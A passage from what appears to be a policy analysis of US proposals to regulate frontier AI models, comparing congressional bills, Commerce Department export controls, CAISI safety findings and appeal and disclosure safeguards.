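| Atlantic Council's safeguards | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | CAISI makes the finding; BIS enforces it | Congress told within 48 hours; orders expire after 30 days | A proposal only |
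| Published BIS control | A model that meets a public definition | BIS | Until BIS changes the rule | Last control on weights rescinded in November |

SAFE AI addresses the poor-fit objection best, because it covers internal use and at least part of alignment work. FRONTIER would also cover internal use, but with fewer binding duties. MONITOR would make the need for approval predictable, though how long approval takes would still depend on the regulator. All three would reduce the need to borrow export or environmental law, which helps with the credibility problem.

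Favouritism is harder to prevent. All three bills would give the power to block a model to the Commerce Department, whose secretary wrote the June letters. MONITOR would require developers to ask for approval every time, giving officials more chances to make improper demands. SAFE AI's evaluators would see a company's unreleased models, which would give officials better evidence but also more leverage over the company.

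Disclosure and appeal would therefore matter a great deal. The July version of FRONTIER included a public register of large frontier developers, but it would have exempted the verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether two companies were treated equally. A short public summary of each decision would be a reasonable compromise. For appeals, the Center for American Progress wants access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction.

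The think tank wants these protections to apply whatever legal authority officials use. A new safety statute wouldn't by itself stop BIS from sending another letter, so an official who disliked the statute's deadlines and appeals could go back to export controls. Congress could prevent this by requiring any restriction on a released model to follow the new procedure, with an exception for the theft or transfer of weights.

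None of the bills is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, which should help. But the sponsors would still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. The three bills have only one Republican sponsor between them, on SAFE AI.

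### Steps that don't need Congress

Commerce could fix some of the problems without a new law. The Atlantic Council wanted it to publish criteria for restricting a released model, including which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be, how much notice is required and how to appeal. Some details of the tests could stay classified. The think tank hoped the August review framework would contain these criteria, but the administration kept the framework secret.

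The Atlantic Council would also let BIS act only after a written finding from CAISI, which knows far more about testing models than BIS does. Both belong to Commerce, so the secretary could adopt this rule in a day, and a successor could drop it just as easily. Under this rule, Lutnick might not have got the finding he needed in June if Anthropic is right that CAISI's researchers thought Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is short of money, though. The Atlantic Council recognises that developers may tell CAISI less if their reports can lead to a ban, so it wants review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

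The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require the written finding of harm for emergency orders, and a report to the congressional commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours. An order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Anthropic order lasted 18 days, so this limit wouldn't have ended it sooner, but it would have weakened the threat to other developers. In the earlier example, OpenAI would accept a 13-day delay to avoid a possible 90-day ban if the chance of the ban was above 14 percent. With a 30-day limit, the chance would have to be above about 43 percent (13/30).

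The required finding must show "broad, ongoing harm", so officials who learned that a model could help make a biological weapon would have to wait to act until it was already hurting people. Requiring a finding of serious and likely harm would be safer.

BIS could also replace its private letters with a published control that defines a class of models by their results on stated tests, lists the countries and users that need a licence, and specifies which safeguards earn an exemption. The H200 rule already does something similar for chips. BIS could still send a letter in an emergency, as it often has for chips, and follow it with a public rule covering every developer with a comparable model.

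This would answer much of the complaint about favouritism and would let foreign customers plan. It wouldn't make the controls fit the risk any better, because a developer's American staff could still use a dangerous model internally. BIS would also need the Remote Access Security Act, or a favourable court ruling, before it could confidently treat a conversation with a chatbot as an export.
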